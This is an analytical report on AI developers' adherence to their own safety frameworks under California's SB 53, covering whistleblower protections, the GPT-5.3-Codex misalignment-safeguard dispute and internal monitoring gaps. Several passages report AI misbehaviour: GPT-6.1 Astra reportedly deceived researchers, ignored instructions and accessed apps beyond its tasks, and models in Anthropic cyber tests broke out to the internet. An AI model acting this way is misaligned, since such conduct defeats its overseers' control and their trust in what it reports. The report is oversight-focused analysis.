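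Other states acted earlier, on August 3, when fifteen attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to preserve its records. Their letter (Iowa Department of Justice, 2026) covers any "policy, procedure, practice, protocol, or oversight" meant to keep tests of OpenAI's models safe, as well as internal complaints and recommendations for more safeguards. The attorneys general warned that a court could punish the company for failing to preserve this material. They cited consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, which do not depend on a company having published a safety framework.

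A safety manual obtained from a company can show what the company knew, but it does not have the force of law. In negligence cases, American courts often let juries consider a defendant's own safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care required, without treating those rules as the legal standard. If a developer had set a limit of five successful attacks on a model and released it after nine, a jury might see the limit as evidence that the developer understood the danger.

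### Whistleblowers

An investigator may not know what to ask for until an employee reports a problem. SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They need only reasonable cause to believe what they report.

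Under that standard, an employee who reports that a three-day delay breached the incident plan needs only a reasonable belief, not proof, that the delay also broke SB 53. OpenAI's published reference to the plan makes that belief easier to defend than it would be if the breach involved a manual that no framework mentions.

Under the law, if an employee shows that they were punished partly for making a report, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with their officers and directors at least every quarter.

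However, the special protection does not cover contractors or engineers whose jobs do not involve safety incidents. Those engineers must rely on California's older, general whistleblower law. The special protection also applies only to reports made to the Attorney General, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, so it does not cover reports to journalists or external reviewers.

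OpenAI's voluntary policy covers more subjects. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says any employee can raise concerns about possible violations of the policy, and promises to investigate them and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action". Employees may also ask for a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. That information could help them notice a breach, but outsiders do not learn how many concerns employees raise or what the company does about them.

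### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, when the Preparedness Framework was almost certainly its designated framework. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity. According to the more cautious system card, the model had passed the company's thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests, so OpenAI could not rule out that the model had High capabilities and treated it as if it did.

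The dispute concerned one line in the Preparedness Framework's list of safeguards for High cybersecurity models: "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment safeguards protect against a model that acts against its developer's wishes, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The line covers OpenAI's own use of a model, so the company could break this commitment without releasing the model.

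In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that the Midas Project argued that the High rating had triggered this requirement and that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place. The system card supports the second claim. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of its coding models for five months, but the monitoring happened after the fact, and the company acknowledged that it therefore could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a Safeguards Report on internal use. So the main disagreement was about whether OpenAI needed the safeguards at all.

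In a note in the system card, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that its wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every High cybersecurity model needed the safeguards for internal use. It said it had meant to require them only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions amounting to something like a cyberattack without human direction. It promised to make this clearer in later versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown long-range autonomy and that OpenAI was sure it had complied with SB 53 and similar laws.

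The wording gives OpenAI some support. The framework describes the risk next to the safeguards that address it, and the passage about models bypassing OpenAI's controls begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". It is reasonable to read a safeguard together with the risk beside it. OpenAI also labeled the list of safeguards "guidelines", although each item begins with an instruction such as "require".

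But the line about misalignment safeguards contains no such condition. OpenAI's reading is also harder to accept because the framework elsewhere lists a model's "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims OpenAI could use to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient. If lack of autonomy is one way to meet the requirement, it is odd to also treat it as a reason the requirement never applied. On the critics' reading, OpenAI could have relied on the model's limited autonomy, but it had to make that argument in a Safeguards Report for the Safety Advisory Group to review.

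A separate table on long-range autonomy requires a misalignment safeguards report "if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories". Read literally, this requirement covers GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI could respond that the table is about long-range autonomy, so the requirement applies only to models that have it.

Nathan Calvin of Encode said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to Gallagher, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, who write about AI safety, reached the same conclusion. The critics' reading is better, although OpenAI's is not absurd.

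Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, its evidence was limited. The company admitted that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of how well models work in a computer's command line. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. According to the system card, US government testers saw GPT-5.3-Codex make progress on hard cybersecurity problems over tens of hours. But those testers were experts who gave the model tasks, so this does not prove that the model could run an attack on its own.

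OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about cybersecurity. It applied the High cybersecurity safeguards because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous, but left out the misalignment safeguards because it had no evidence that the model was autonomous enough to need them. If it had been equally cautious about both, the framework as OpenAI read it would have required the misalignment safeguards too.

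The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should at least have clarified the wording before releasing the model, which SB 53 would have allowed. If OpenAI's note narrowed the original commitment, it was arguably a material change that required OpenAI to publish a new version, and OpenAI is not known to have done so in the weeks that followed. If the note only explained what the words had always meant, OpenAI did not have to publish anything more.

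The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public enforcement action over the release is known. An honest misreading would not excuse a breach of the adherence duty. A court could still have to decide whose reading was right, but nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to decide that before the model's release.

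### Could critics bring the same complaint now?

Critics would struggle to bring the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint under the framework OpenAI designated in May 2026. Its second tier for cyberattacks resembles the old High threshold, but the framework attaches no misalignment safeguard to it. OpenAI promises only "appropriate" measures that reduce risk to an acceptable level. Critics would have to show that the measures were inappropriate or the remaining risk unacceptable, and OpenAI defines both standards in general terms.

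The new framework has separate tiers for loss of control, which now include the concern that a model might sabotage research. A model reaches the second tier if it can reliably evade detection and its impact is broadly equivalent to that of a human expert doing complex, sustained work. Reaching this tier does not trigger a named safeguard either. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, apart from the parts about AI improving itself. It also says the framework covers models used inside the company only "in some cases", when the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

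Critics would still have some arguments. OpenAI says it documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, so an investigator could ask for that document and seek a penalty if it did not exist. OpenAI also says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. Critics could argue that it should do the same for autonomy, but the company presents this as an example of past caution, not a rule for every case.

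The new framework also includes the sentence "The PF and FGF together describe OpenAI's practices", referring to the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework. If OpenAI abandoned a practice in the Preparedness Framework but kept publishing that sentence, the state could argue that the company was misleading the public. The good-faith exception would apply to that argument because it concerns truthfulness. In February, critics could rely on the adherence duty and a specific instruction, but since May that instruction has been in a voluntary policy.

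### The model OpenAI held back

A company may follow an internal standard even when no law requires it to. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters.

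*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report on those tests. The model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

The general idea behind the standard was public. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists signs that a model is safe to rely on, including that it consistently follows instructions and shows "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception or scheming. The designated framework covers this in much less detail, because its loss-of-control tiers mainly measure what a model can do, not how often it misbehaves. Neither document contains a maximum rate of deception or identifies the alignment tests a model must pass.

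If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra with the same test results, critics could have called the model's behavior unacceptable but could not have pointed to a published number it had missed. Employees who knew the internal standard could have said the company was ignoring it.

The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's internal standards can stop a release, but weaker evidence that they would do so whenever safety conflicted with profit. A model that ignores instructions and uses applications without permission is also a poor product, and another failure would have been unusually damaging while OpenAI was under investigation over the Hugging Face incident. Outsiders also hear about the models that companies hold back, but may never hear about one that passed because managers relaxed an unpublished standard.

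### Lapses that Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic has reported several failures to follow its own procedures. In its October 2024 review of the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late. It had also been unclear about where staff should record changes to its provisional tests, and had run some tests without standard techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk. It responded by making the policy more flexible and improving how it tracked compliance.

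These were small failures, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting them. They also show that outsiders depend on published rules to judge a failure. Readers could understand why a three-day delay mattered because the three-month deadline was public. The problem with the testing techniques was harder to judge because readers knew less about what a proper test required.

METR found a miscounted answer in the employee survey in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. The miscount may not have broken a written procedure, but it shows that a company can follow the required steps and still report the result incorrectly. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had carried out a survey and published a report would have missed the error.

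The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed between July and September were more serious. They happened during cybersecurity tests because a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, although Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation. Such an incident might happen because staff skipped a required check, the check was inadequate, or the company had no check. Each cause calls for a different remedy, and an outsider cannot identify the cause without seeing the internal procedure.

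OpenAI's monitoring raises the same problem. The letter from the Iowa Department of Justice quotes press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests of the models involved in the Hugging Face incident. It also quotes a report that OpenAI often ran several tests at once, producing so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. Staff may have broken an internal rule if one required continuous monitoring, but if monitoring was optional, they may have left the model unwatched without breaking any rule.

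Anthropic has more disclosed lapses than other companies, but it also publishes more reports and has let METR examine more of its work, so outsiders have had more chances to hear about its mistakes. The longer list does not mean that Anthropic breaks its rules more often.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

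The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI may have had a legitimate rule about what employees could share with an evaluator, and the researchers may have broken it while trying to help METR do its work. To judge whether the punishment was fair, outsiders would need to see the rule, the messages and how OpenAI had treated similar cases.

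The case also shows a gap in SB 53's list of protected recipients. The law clearly protects an employee who tells the Attorney General about a suspected violation, but it may not protect one who gives the same information to METR, even though METR is more likely to understand its technical significance. The researchers' public accounts do not establish that they were reporting a violation of SB 53, so the law might not have protected them in any case.

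If OpenAI's account is accurate, the company strictly enforced an internal procedure that protected its information, which is weak evidence of how strictly it enforces its rules on testing and safeguards. If the researchers' account is accurate, the dismissals may make other employees less willing to report breaches of those rules. Either way, a company that wants employees to help reviewers needs to tell them clearly what they may share.

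### What outsiders can learn about compliance

Outsiders usually learn about an internal breach because the company discloses it, a reviewer finds it, an employee reports it, or something goes wrong. They can use this evidence to prove that a company broke a particular rule, but they can't tell how often staff follow the rules because they don't know how many breaches went unnoticed or unreported.

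Even the company may not know whether it has violated its own procedures, so its statement that it has found no violations is only as reliable as its methods for finding them. Anthropic's first search of its test transcripts missed the set that contained the fourth break-in. According to the California Attorney General's lawsuit, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

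An external reviewer can test those methods by choosing a sample of decisions and comparing the internal rule, the test results and the final approval for each. The sample would be less useful if the company chose it, because the company could leave out decisions that went badly. The reviewer would also need earlier versions of the rules. Otherwise, a company could raise its limit from five successful attacks to ten after a model failed, and its records would appear to show that the model passed.

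Starting in January 2027, SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish anonymized, aggregate information each year about the whistleblower reports the office reviews. Few reports could mean that companies follow their rules or that employees are afraid to speak. California's suit against OpenAI may be more informative if it reaches trial, because the state could introduce the company's internal procedures and its records of following them as evidence.
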